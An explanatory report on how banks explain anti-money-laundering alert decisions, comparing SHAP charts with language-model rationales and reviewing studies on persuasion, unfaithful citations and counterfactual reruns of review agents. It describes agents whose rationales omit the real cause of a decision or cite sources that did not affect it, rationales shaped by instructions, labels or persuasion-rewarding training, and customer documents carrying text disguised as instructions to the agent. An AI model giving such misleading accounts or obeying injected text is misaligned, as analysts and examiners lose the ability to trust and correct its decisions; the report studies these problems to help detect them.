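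Only GPT-4's effect is large. Ratings in the three groups already differed by up to 0.78 before raters saw any argument, so differences between raters may matter more than the two smaller gains. The methods of persuasion are more informative. A language model classified 67 to 79 percent of the arguments about common-sense questions as using selective evidence. In a second task, about whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90 percent of the arguments reframed the question.

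In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue both for and against the same answers. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for "bedroom" by saying that bedrooms are private, and against it by saying that many people share them. The table shows how such arguments changed plausibility ratings, on a five-point scale, for answers about social situations.

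| Answer | Argument shown | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | For | +0.47 | +0.88 | +0.82 |
| Wrong | Against | −0.49 | −0.74 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | Both | +0.05 | +0.16 | +0.22 |
| Correct | For | −0.26 | +0.26 | +0.42 |
| Correct | Against | −1.39 | −1.70 | −1.09 |
| Correct | Both | −0.75 | −0.60 | −0.32 |

For wrong answers, the arguments for and against shifted people's ratings by almost the same amount in opposite directions, so showing both nearly cancelled the effect. But showing both also made people doubt correct answers. Even an argument for a correct answer lowered people's ratings, which Palta and colleagues suggest is because calling something obvious "plausible" undersells it. A bank that gave its analysts both sides of every alert might protect them from one-sided rationales but leave them less sure of sound decisions.

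The import firm's file would support either closing or escalating the alert. A model told to defend closing it could cite the matching invoice and the market traders who pay in cash. A model told to defend escalating it could cite nine deposits just under the threshold, the wire within 48 hours and the new foreign counterparty. Every fact in both rationales would be true, so checking the facts could not show that the bank had told the model which conclusion to defend. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible rationale shows only that a model can write rationales, not that it can identify the source of a decision.

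### Instructions, labels and training

A bank can also influence the rationale less directly, for example by telling the agent to sound confident, state a lawful purpose or leave out earlier alerts. Such instructions may change the decision too. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) asked language models to make risky choices and explain them. When the explanation had to be one sentence, most models chose more like an idealised rational agent than when they gave no explanation. Asking for a longer mathematical explanation often reversed part of this shift. A bank that asks its agent for shorter case notes should therefore check whether the dispositions have changed.

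Labels in the file can have a similar effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models choose the better of two summaries and give reasons. They kept the texts the same but added correct labels, swapped labels or impressive but meaningless badges. Both the choices and the reasons shifted towards the labels, and longer or more confident wording also swayed the models. They separately measured how much the reasons changed when the choice did not. A "trusted customer" badge in the import firm's file could similarly change the stated reasons for closing the alert without changing the decision to close it.

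Tapwal and colleagues' defence has the model write short notes with quoted evidence on each criterion before it states a preference. The notes are then locked, and the model must base its scores and final choice on them alone. They report that this made choices and reasons much less sensitive to labels. The defence would not help if the notes were selective from the start, for example if the agent never recorded the earlier closure.

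Training can make a model's rationales persuasive even if no one instructs it to persuade. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that became decisive but pliable by learning from its own judgments of moral arguments. Such a model learns only what its judge rewards. The paper compared two judges with human ratings of argument quality. The judges agreed with people 93 to 95 percent of the time when people strongly preferred one argument, but only 55 to 57 percent of the time when the human ratings were nearly tied.

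Even a judge whose ratings always matched people's would reward good arguments rather than true accounts of a decision. A developer who trained an agent on rationales that analysts had approved would have the same problem. Approval shows that an analyst found the rationale convincing, so the agent would learn to convince analysts, even if nobody intended to deceive them.

### Text supplied by the customer

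A customer can change its score by changing its transactions. If the import firm had kept each deposit below $9,000, its count of near-threshold deposits would have been zero and its score would probably have been lower. A SHAP chart of that score would still be accurate, because the firm would have changed the input rather than the explanation.

An agent also reads what the customer writes, such as invoices, payment references, a website or a letter answering the bank's questions. The closest available evidence comes from law, where *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models judge disputes argued by other models. The stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71 percent of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63 to over 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge.

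Both sides had an advocate in those disputes, but in an alert review the customer may be the only party that sends the agent an argument, and nobody has to argue for escalation. The import firm could use a language model to write a better letter about its cash trade, which would add no evidence but might make closure more likely. A document can also contain text disguised as an instruction to the agent, which is a particular risk because a language model receives its real instructions and the customer's documents as one stream of text.

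A rationale influenced in this way can still be faithful. If the letter persuaded the agent and the rationale cites the letter as a reason, the analyst knows what to check. The danger is greater when the agent repeats the customer's claim as fact. For example, if the agent writes "the firm sells to traders who pay in cash" without adding "the owner states that", the analyst can't tell from the sentence that the claim came from the customer. A bank could require its agent to mark every claim as verified or stated by the customer.

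### Effort, traces and checks

Someone can manipulate a feature attribution by building a model for that purpose, or just by shortening the chart that shows the attribution. One sentence in the language model's instructions, or one letter from a customer, can be enough to manipulate a rationale.

| Manipulation | Effort | Trace | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that recognises artificial cases | High | Model file | Compare scores of similar real customers |
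| Selected baseline | Moderate | Reference data | Recompute with an independent baseline |
| Regrouped features | Low | Data-preparation code | Compare the shares' total with the recorded score |
| Shortened chart | Very low | Missing features | Recompute all shares |
| Rationale written to order | Very low | Instructions, if kept | Rerun without the request |
| Training that rewards persuasion | High, or unintended | None in the case file | Rerun with evidence changed |
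| Persuasive customer text | Low | Customer's document | Rerun with neutral wording |

An examiner can do a basic check of a SHAP explanation by recomputing the shares from the stored model, baseline and settings. This would expose an edited or shortened chart, but not a selectively chosen baseline or a model that recognises artificial cases, because recomputing would give the same misleading shares. To detect those, the examiner has to choose the baseline and query the model independently.

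*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* concludes that an examiner who can query the model no longer needs the provider's explanations. That is right for checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature, but less convincing for a file like the import firm's, where the chart also records what the analyst saw.

Because no equivalent calculation can reproduce a rationale, the examiner has to run the agent many times, with and without the suspect instruction, label or letter, and compare the dispositions and reasons. This works only while the original version of the language model is available, and an outside provider may withdraw that version before the examination.

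## What analysts and examiners can read and use

An explanation can be of little use even if nobody has manipulated it. An analyst may have only minutes to decide on an alert, and an examiner may open the file months later without access to the model. A bank can explain the import firm's score to them with a chart or a paragraph, and they can check different things in each.

### One score as a chart and as a paragraph

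A SHAP chart of the score starts at −4.0, the model's average output in log-odds. From there, three bars extend end to end to the right: 2.42 for the nine near-threshold deposits, 1.82 for the fast outflow and 0.37 for the five-month-old account. The last bar ends at 0.6, a probability of 65 percent.

A language model that received the same numbers might write this:

> The customer made nine cash deposits just under $10,000 in 30 days, then sent out 94 percent of the money within 48 hours. This suggests that the customer is splitting up cash to avoid a report. The account is only five months old, which adds slightly to the risk.

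With the chart, an analyst can see how large each share is, check that the bars add up to the recorded score, and count the deposits in the transaction list. But the sizes mean little to someone who doesn't know what log-odds or baselines are.

Reading the paragraph takes no such training. Its first and third sentences agree with the chart, but nothing in the chart supports the second, because the scoring model has no feature for the owner's purpose. According to FinCEN's answers, near-threshold deposits require a SAR only if there is some sign of that purpose, so the unsupported sentence is the one most likely to affect the disposition.

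The word "then" also adds the idea that the deposits and the outflow form one pattern. That is right for this model, but the language model could not have learned it from the three shares. It would probably write the same sentence about a model that added two separate effects.

### OCBC's narratives for money-mule alerts

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, gives its analysts paragraphs of this kind for alerts about money mules, whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. Zhang and colleagues, who work at the bank, describe the system. LightGBM computes each customer's probability of being a mule from 280 features. TreeSHAP then divides the score among the features, and a language model turns the ten largest shares into text.

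The training data began with 2,176 records, 77 percent of which were labelled as mules based on police seizure orders or analysts' reviews. The bank then added unlabelled customers as presumed non-mules until there were five for every mule. The model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but the analysts can investigate only about 100, so the bank raises alerts at a score of 0.8.

For each of the ten features, the language model receives a plain description, the customer's value, the median and 90th percentile across all cases, and the SHAP share. It must list red flags, give the reasons and features behind each one, and avoid speculation. The bank compared three open-weight models that it could run on its own hardware. Evaluators scored the models' texts for 20 alerts from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written which text.

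| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Fit with known mule patterns | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Usable in a case write-up | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

OCBC chose GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate and fastest of the candidates. It gave the analyst an average of 2.8 red flags per alert to explain a score based on 280 features.

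The most common errors across the models were exaggerated SHAP values, occasionally ten times too large, and misreadings of the ratio of money received to money sent. In the import firm's case, a tenfold error would raise the SHAP value for account age from 0.37 to 3.7 and make it look like the main cause of the alert.

All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules. The language model is prompted for red flags that explain the score, so it may also produce them for an innocent customer. Only a test on alerts that analysts had cleared could show how often this happens.

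One of the two published narratives contains a subtler error. It states that the customer has "been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that someone may be misusing established accounts. The scoring model's features include the number of days since the customer's birth, so 32 years is probably the customer's age, not the age of any account. The analyst confirmed the alert as a mule case, so the outcome did not reveal the mistake.

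Customer age was the most important feature overall, with an average absolute share of 1.31 in log-odds. Older customers tended to get higher scores, which Zhang and colleagues suggest may reflect greater vulnerability to recruitment. The bank excludes gender and ethnicity but keeps age and geography, which it treats as needing explicit oversight. A narrative that presents age as a red flag could lead an analyst to suspect a customer whom criminals were exploiting.

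The top 15 features accounted for about 46 percent of the total attribution across 400 test customers. A single customer's ten largest features may account for more than that, but the analyst cannot tell from the narrative how much it leaves out. Adding a line with the combined share of the other 270 features would fix this.

Even people who build such systems can misread whether a feature attribution raises or lowers the risk score. Zhang and colleagues found that low transaction activity pushed SHAP values down, which means lower risk, but they concluded that inactivity is the stronger indicator of a mule account.

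After the bank introduced the system, analysts confirmed 89 percent of alerts as mules, compared with 61 percent under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to about 269 a month. These figures compare the whole system with five rule-based reports. No group of analysts worked with the new scores but without the narratives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the narratives' effect.

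The analysts who confirmed the alerts had read the narratives, so persuasive text could have raised the confirmation rate without any improvement in detection. The bank also feeds confirmed cases back into the training data, so a mistaken confirmation could influence later scores.

The evidence on the narratives themselves is feedback from a team of three analysts. They had found the SHAP charts in an earlier version of the system slow to interpret. They reported that the narratives took less mental effort and drew their attention to non-financial warning signs they did not usually monitor. They also said the narratives could help them pick out higher-risk customers whose transaction values were still low and monitor them for a few weeks. The bank gives no measurements of time saved or mistakes avoided.

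### Checking a narrative against its numbers

One clear advantage of a narrative based on SHAP values over an agent's rationale is that the bank has the numbers behind it. A program can check that each feature in the text was among the ten supplied and that the text gives its value and direction correctly. It would catch a tenfold error by comparing the value in the text with the one supplied.

*Explingo* (2024) automates more of this by having one language model write the narrative and another grade it, which together cost about 0.38 cents per narrative with GPT-4o. But the grader made mistakes on comparative words such as "larger", which are hard to score without knowing the point of comparison. *Explingo* warns that narratives people can trust may be difficult to generate in high-risk fields without a highly accurate grader. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds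 a step in which the writing model revises its text using a list of faithfulness and coherence problems.

Some errors are easy to find this way. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) includes a narrative by GPT-4 about a rejected loan applicant. GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lives in their own house, although the data in the prompt listed "rent". It also called savings of less than 100 Deutsche Marks "significant". A program could catch the first error because it plainly contradicts the data, but catching the second requires some knowledge of what counts as significant savings.

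*How good is my story?* (2024) notes that a language model may also add assumptions that nobody can check against the SHAP table, such as the import firm's supposed wish to avoid a report. The paper judges the narrative against the table, which assumes that the table describes the model faithfully. A bank has to establish that separately, because a narrative can match the table and still mislead analysts if the table is misleading.

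An agent's rationale normally comes without a table of feature attributions, so analysts and examiners have nothing in the case file to compare with the agent's stated reason for closing an alert.

### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Studies that measure whether people prefer an explanation, work faster with it and make better decisions because of it often get different answers for each. Two older experiments tested feature attributions on people whose work resembles alert review. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions from an online retailer. They first saw only the transaction data, then also the scoring model's score, and finally an explanation from one of three attribution methods (SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter).

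*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts in a more realistic setting. Fraud made up 15 percent of the transactions instead of half, and the analysts could escalate a case as well as approve or decline it. Each condition had 500 transactions, and in two new conditions the analysts saw explanations made of random or irrelevant features.

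They also measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned, instead of accuracy. Approving a fraudulent transaction counted as a loss of three times its value, and refusing a genuine one as a loss of 0.8 times its value. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because approving every transaction would have been correct about 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

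| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With random features | – | – | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 9.7% | 62.2 |

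In the 2021 experiment, the score made analysts faster but lowered their accuracy to barely above chance. Adding explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but none of the differences between the explanations and the score alone was statistically significant. In the 2022 experiment, the score again saved time, while explanations added 6 to 16 seconds per decision and did not significantly change the revenue lost. Explanations made of random features did about as well as real ones.

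The analysts nevertheless felt more certain with explanations. They were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone, 27 percent with SHAP and 36 percent with LIME, the method with the highest revenue loss. They could recognise a poor explanation, since they rated the information much lower when the explanation was random or irrelevant, but good explanations didn't measurably improve their decisions.

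The study had only three analysts, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order. The SHAP explanations came first and the random and irrelevant ones last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. In interviews, they told Amarasinghe and colleagues that explanations did point them to parts of the data. They wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, and they suggested that the screen could display the relevant records prominently. For the import firm, the screen might open on the nine deposits and the wire instead of showing a chart beside the full transaction list.

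### Understanding the model and deciding well

In one of their four surveys, Martens and colleagues asked 68 people to act as bank employees reviewing loan applications. Each person answered four questions using a SHAP chart and four using a narrative that GPT-4 had written from SHAP values.

| Question | Narrative | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
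| How would changes in two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first result probably overstates the benefit of the narratives, because the prompt told GPT-4 to end each one with a summary, while readers of the chart had to compose their own. On the fourth question, people agreed with the model equally often in both formats, so understanding its reasons better did not make them more likely to do so. The survey did not measure whether their decisions were correct.

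About 72 percent of respondents preferred the narratives for speed but took 10.6 percent longer to answer when using them. A bank that asked its analysts which format was faster could therefore get the wrong answer. In a separate survey, 80 percent of a general audience said the narratives made them more confident in their understanding, compared with 39 percent of data scientists judging them for their own use. Five of the data scientists objected that the narratives contained assumptions that might not be correct.

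### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

The experiments with SHAP charts came before language models could write a fluent reason for every decision. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how such reasons affected 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a language model, without knowing that it was wrong half the time. The model's answers came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The table shows how often people were right, and its last column averages the other two columns.

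| Shown with the model's answer | Model right | Model wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases. If the model had been right 90 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, explanations with sources would have given the highest overall accuracy, 74 percent compared with 69 percent for sources alone. But people would still have caught fewer of the model's mistakes than with sources alone. A bank that judged its agent's rationales by overall accuracy could miss this, even though it has an analyst in the loop in large part to catch mistaken closures.

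People also noticed more errors when an explanation contradicted itself. When the answer was wrong, they were right 30.3 percent of the time if the explanation was inconsistent and 16.7 percent if it was consistent. Better writing could, without improving the decision, remove the contradictions that help people notice errors.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When an answer came with sources but was wrong, participants who opened at least one source were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who opened none. Part of this gap may be because more careful people open more sources. The paper suggests placing sources above the explanation. In the import firm's file, the analyst would then see the invoice before reading the agent's explanation of why it is convincing.

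Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested a task closer to scoring. They asked 320 people to judge from a table of facts whether a student would pass a course or whether a person had a high income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. Neutral ones significantly increased how often people followed the prediction, and much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions.

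Extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than neutral ones, perhaps because readers distrusted the exaggeration. They also slowed decisions, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. Banks would normally ask for the neutral style, so avoiding sales language would not remove the problem.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested narratives based on SHAP values on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 instead of people. The two models judged how far off a forecast of household electricity use would be. They were right in 45.0 percent of cases with the SHAP values alone, 47.9 percent with the correct narrative and 45.8 percent with a narrative about a different week. None of these differences was statistically significant. Both kinds of narrative raised the models' stated confidence by similar amounts, though the increase from the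 wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance.

In another test, the researchers changed the forecasting model's inputs to values abnormal for the season. Readers recognised 30 percent of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they had no narrative, but only 15 percent when they had one. The narratives described the SHAP values for the false inputs as if they made sense. A bank could have the same problem if a data error gave the import firm an outflow many times its cash intake. The narrative might describe an unusually fast outflow instead of a possible data error. Lukassen and colleagues recommend showing a separate warning about unusual inputs, preferably before the narrative.

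In *LLM4Trust* (2026), by contrast, explanations from a language model improved volunteers' accuracy by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent. The 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether one party should trust another. The group was small, and an explanation can improve accuracy just by revealing the model's correct answer. To measure the value of the reasons themselves, an experiment has to show everyone the model's answer, as Marusich and colleagues did.

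Experienced analysts might be harder to mislead than these volunteers because they know what laundering looks like. But they also handle far more cases, and a fluent rationale gives them a familiar story, which might make them easier to mislead. A bank could test this by mixing alerts with known answers into the normal queue and showing analysts the agent's proposal with and without its rationale. It would then count how many wrong proposals they reject as well as how many alerts they complete.

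### What an examiner can learn from a sample of files

An examiner has less to work with than an analyst does. The examiner reviews past activity and a decision the bank has already made, using a file that usually contains the explanation but not the model that produced the score or the agent that closed the alert. Without the model, the examiner can add up the bars of a SHAP chart but cannot check whether any one bar is the right size.

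Reading more files helps only with errors that are visible in a file. Suppose 5 percent of the bank's closures cite a document that is missing or says something else. A random sample of 30 files then has a 79 percent chance of containing at least one:

1 − 0.95^30 = 0.79

If the agent instead cites genuine invoices that did not affect its decisions, each file looks sound on its own, no matter how many the examiner opens.

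An examiner can still compare files, which an analyst working through a queue rarely has time to do. If the bank closed the import firm's alert because of a matching invoice but escalated a very similar firm that also had one, the invoice cannot be the whole reason. A note about cash-paying traders might explain the difference, or nothing in the files might. Unexplained differences of this kind were part of the Dutch central bank's case against Bunq. The comparison works best if the bank records its reasons in a consistent form, since free text can make cases look more or less similar than they are.

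### What supervisors expect from an explanation

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, reviews what supervisors in several countries expect. According to the paper, most existing guidance on models does not mention explainability directly. The guidance does require banks to document, validate and understand their models, which is hard to do without some form of explanation. The paper predates the US agencies' new guidance of April 2026.

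According to the paper, explanations of a model's overall behavior matter more to developers, validators and regulators, while explanations of a single output matter more to customers. That division suits loan applications better than alerts. An examiner who asks why the bank closed the import firm's alert needs an explanation of that decision, not a general description of the scoring model.

Supervisors also expect the level of detail to depend on the reader. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors expects auditors and supervisors to need more technical information than policyholders. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, looked more closely at explainability where a firm had to justify decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. Its assessment included what drives an application's results and how the application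 behaves under different conditions. A single SHAP chart or rationale covers only one set of conditions, so a bank would also need test results. cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system* notes that FINMA made explainability a key point for banks in its December 2024 guidance.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are cautious about SHAP, LIME and the written reasoning of language models. They note that there is no accepted standard for judging whether an explanation is correct. Singapore's monetary authority also found a general lack of established methods for explaining the outputs of generative AI.

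For complex models, they mainly suggest using several explanation methods, because a single method may not be informative enough. This could help an examiner if the bank chooses the methods in advance and states what each one compares.

The paper also proposes letting banks use some models that fall short of the usual explainability standards if they perform clearly better and the bank adds safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and a way to stop the model quickly. This exception seems reasonable for a scoring model whose results a bank can compare with later outcomes. It is harder to apply to an agent that closes alerts, because a bank may never learn which closures were wrong and so cannot easily show that the agent performs better.

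*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports interviews with 20 finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators. The interviewees required any system to be accurate and compliant. Ease of understanding affected whether people trusted a system, used it and could defend it. This kind of usefulness is no substitute for faithfulness, because a fluent rationale may be easy to defend to an examiner even if it gives the wrong reasons for the decision.

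Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that supervisors will have to train staff to understand the explanations firms submit, and call this "no trivial task". Neither their paper nor any of the user studies above tested examiners, so they provide no evidence that a chart, a narrative or an agent's rationale helps an examiner find a badly decided alert. A supervisor could test this by planting known flaws in a set of closed files and giving different examiners the same files with different explanations. One group should get only the transactions and documents, because an explanation might make examiners miss flaws they would otherwise have found.

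## Changing the case file and running the agent again

An examiner with both a SHAP chart and the agent's rationale for the import firm's alert still cannot tell what drove the disposition. The chart explains the score, which the model calculated before anyone opened the case file. The rationale covers the disposition, but it is the agent's own account. A more direct approach is to change one item in the file, have the agent repeat the whole review many times with and without the change, and compare how often it escalates the alert.

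### When the agent disagrees with the score

In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026), a boosted-tree model scored synthetic mobile-money transactions for fraud. An agent based on Llama 3.3 70B investigated 60 of the transactions, half of them fraudulent, with scores between 0.2 and 0.8. Its tools returned the transaction details, the score with its five largest SHAP values, the accounts' other transfers, and the distance to the most similar known cases of fraud and of legitimate activity.

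In 52 cases, the agent made the same decision as a cut-off of 0.5 on the score alone would have. In the other eight, the score indicated fraud but the agent cleared the transaction, each time citing a closer match among the legitimate cases. Six of those eight transactions were fraudulent. Overall, the agent was right in 39 cases and the score in 43, but with so few disagreements the difference could easily be chance.

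One of these transactions had a score of 0.677, and its two largest SHAP values pointed to fraud. In its rationale, the agent called the score "the strongest piece of evidence" but cleared the transaction, saying it was closer to the nearest legitimate case (a distance of 0.014) than to the nearest fraud (0.072). The transaction was fraudulent. A SHAP chart could accurately explain the score and still point the opposite way from the agent's decision.

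The rationale names the distances, which seems to fill this gap, but Sharma did not remove them and run the agent again. The agent also fetched its evidence in the same order every time, with the distances last, so they may have mattered partly because the agent had just read them.

### Three versions of one case file

Suppose the import firm's file also contains a note that the bank never verified the firm's source of funds. This time the agent escalates the alert, and its rationale cites the near-threshold deposits but not the note. The bank could test the rationale as follows.

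1. It fixes the model version, instructions, tools and sampling settings, and freezes the records that the tools search.
2. It makes one copy of the file without the deposit pattern and another without the note, and hides the missing item from every tool.
3. It writes down which dispositions should change if the rationale is right.
4. It runs the whole review 20 times on each version and resets anything the agent changed between runs.
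5. It counts the escalations and lists failed runs separately.

Khatchadourian warns that a fixed list of tool responses is not enough for the first step, because the agent may make a new request. The frozen records therefore have to be searchable, or the bank needs a rule for requests that match nothing.

These are invented results.

| Version of the file | Escalated | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
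| Original | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Without the deposit pattern | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| Without the source-of-funds note | 4 of 20 | 20% | 8–42% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than a simple plus-or-minus margin for small samples and extreme rates. If p is the escalation rate in n runs and z is 1.96, the limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

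Removing the note lowered the escalation rate by 75 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 46 to 88. The agent's decision clearly depended on the note, so the rationale left out the decision's main cause. Removing the deposit pattern lowered the rate by 5 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 15. The deposits may have had some effect, but a much smaller one than the note. If 200 runs of each version gave the same rates, the interval would narrow to a fall of about 0 to 10 points.

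The escalation itself may well be right. Near-threshold deposits alone do not require a SAR, so the unverified source of funds would have been a better reason to give. Without the note, the agent failed to escalate in 16 of 20 runs, even though all nine deposits were still there. In other files, it might therefore wrongly close the alert on a customer who is plainly structuring cash but whose source of funds the bank has verified. An examiner who read only the rationale would expect the agent to escalate that alert.

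The test measures what the agent tends to do, so it can't prove what happened in the original run, but it can set a lower limit on how many escalations depended on the note. If the measured rates are right, about 95 of 100 runs escalate with the note and 20 without it, so at least 75 of the 95 escalations with the note, or 79 percent, would not have happened without it.

Comparing one run of each version would be far less reliable. If an agent escalates 90 percent of the time whatever the file contains, two runs will differ 18 percent of the time by chance. In Khatchadourian's tests on synthetic compliance alerts, all runs agreed on between 68 and 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to zero may not solve this, because *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) found that the steps of a commercially released research agent still varied between runs at that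 setting.

### Valid citations and faithful reasons

The rationale in this example would pass any citation check, because the deposits exist and fit a known laundering pattern. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation correct if its source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also has a causal link to the answer.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) showed how weak that link can be. They had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words of an answer to the end of a passage the model had not cited for it and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary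 of a Batman cartoon.

The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15 percent of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 3 percent on a set of web pages. Three search agents built from the same model and trained further to give correct answers did no better. An alert agent might also cite whichever document happens to share its wording, though larger models may do this less.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tests whether a model's verdict depends on the legal authority it names. Seven open models had to name the treaty article, precedent or contract clause behind their decision, and named the right one in 67 to 100 percent of answers. The researchers then kept the facts and replaced the authority with an unrelated one, which changed 30 to 77 percent of verdicts in European human rights and US Supreme Court cases.

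An unchanged verdict is not always a mistake, since two authorities can lead to the same result. A stricter comparison used only the contract cases in which the right answer changed. The models changed their answers in 50 to 67 percent of these cases, but each model had only 12 of them.

Sadhu and colleagues also reworded a question without changing its meaning, which changed 14 to 23 percent of verdicts. A bank should therefore add a fourth version of the import firm's file with a harmless edit, such as a reworded address line, and check that the escalation rate stays about the same. *HOLogicBench* (2026) includes, for each of 250 law and finance cases, one edit that should change the decision and one that should not.

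### Evidence removal in alert triage

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, by Torres, Cheng and Hu, is the fullest published attempt to include such checks in alert review. For each alert, their program collects a small bundle of policy text, customer records, the alert's trigger, transactions and similar past cases, in which every item has an identifier. A language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and must cite at least one item in every paragraph of its rationale. A verifier rejects citations of items outside the bundle and amounts or dates that conflict with the evidence, and the model tries again.

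The counterfactual checks start from the reasons the language model gave. The model proposes small edits, such as removing a structuring pattern or a cited document, and rules exclude impossible edits, such as negative amounts. A separate validator, which can be a set of policy rules or a small scoring model, then judges the edited alert. The program accepts an edit only if the validator's decision or risk score changes and the language model's new rationale fits the edited facts.

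Torres and colleagues used synthetic data. Their main dataset has 20,000 alerts and more than 16 million transactions, which its creators generated from a statistical model of confidential records from the bank Spar Nord. They also used AMLSim, a simulator that plants known laundering patterns. They trained on the earliest 70 percent of alerts and tested on the latest 20 percent. They treated suspicious alerts as "escalate", normal ones as "dismiss" and borderline ones as "monitor".

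| Method | PR-AUC | Escalation F1 | Citation validity | Evidence support | Flip rate | Faithfulness under removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.41 | 0.29 | – | – | – | – |
| Boosted trees | 0.63 | 0.51 | – | – | – | – |
| Graph neural network | 0.69 | 0.56 | – | – | – | – |
| Language model alone | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| With retrieved evidence | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
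| With evidence and checks | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

PR-AUC measures how well a method ranks suspicious alerts above normal ones when suspicious ones are rare. Citation validity is the proportion of cited items that exist in the bundle. Evidence support is the proportion of sentences whose cited items contain the names and numbers in the sentence. To test faithfulness under removal, the researchers removed an important cited item and reran the model. A faithful model would stop citing that item and adjust its rationale or decision.

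The full system was more accurate than the fixed rules mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. It caught 75 percent of suspicious alerts, compared with 78 percent for the rules, but 53 percent of its escalations were correct, compared with 18 percent for the rules. Errors in amounts and dates fell from 0.11 with the language model alone to 0.03 with the full system, and invented policy fell from 0.14 to 0.02.

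Retrieval raised citation validity from 0.62 to 0.96, but faithfulness under removal reached only 0.57, meaning the model often failed to respond properly when an item it had cited was removed. The checks raised faithfulness to 0.76, so the model still failed about a quarter of the tests.

Even 0.76 may be too high. The verifier rejects citations of missing items, so the model has to stop citing a removed document whether or not it had relied on that document. A model that rewrites its rationale but keeps its decision might also pass. The test also removes only cited items, so it would remove the import firm's deposits but never the source-of-funds note.

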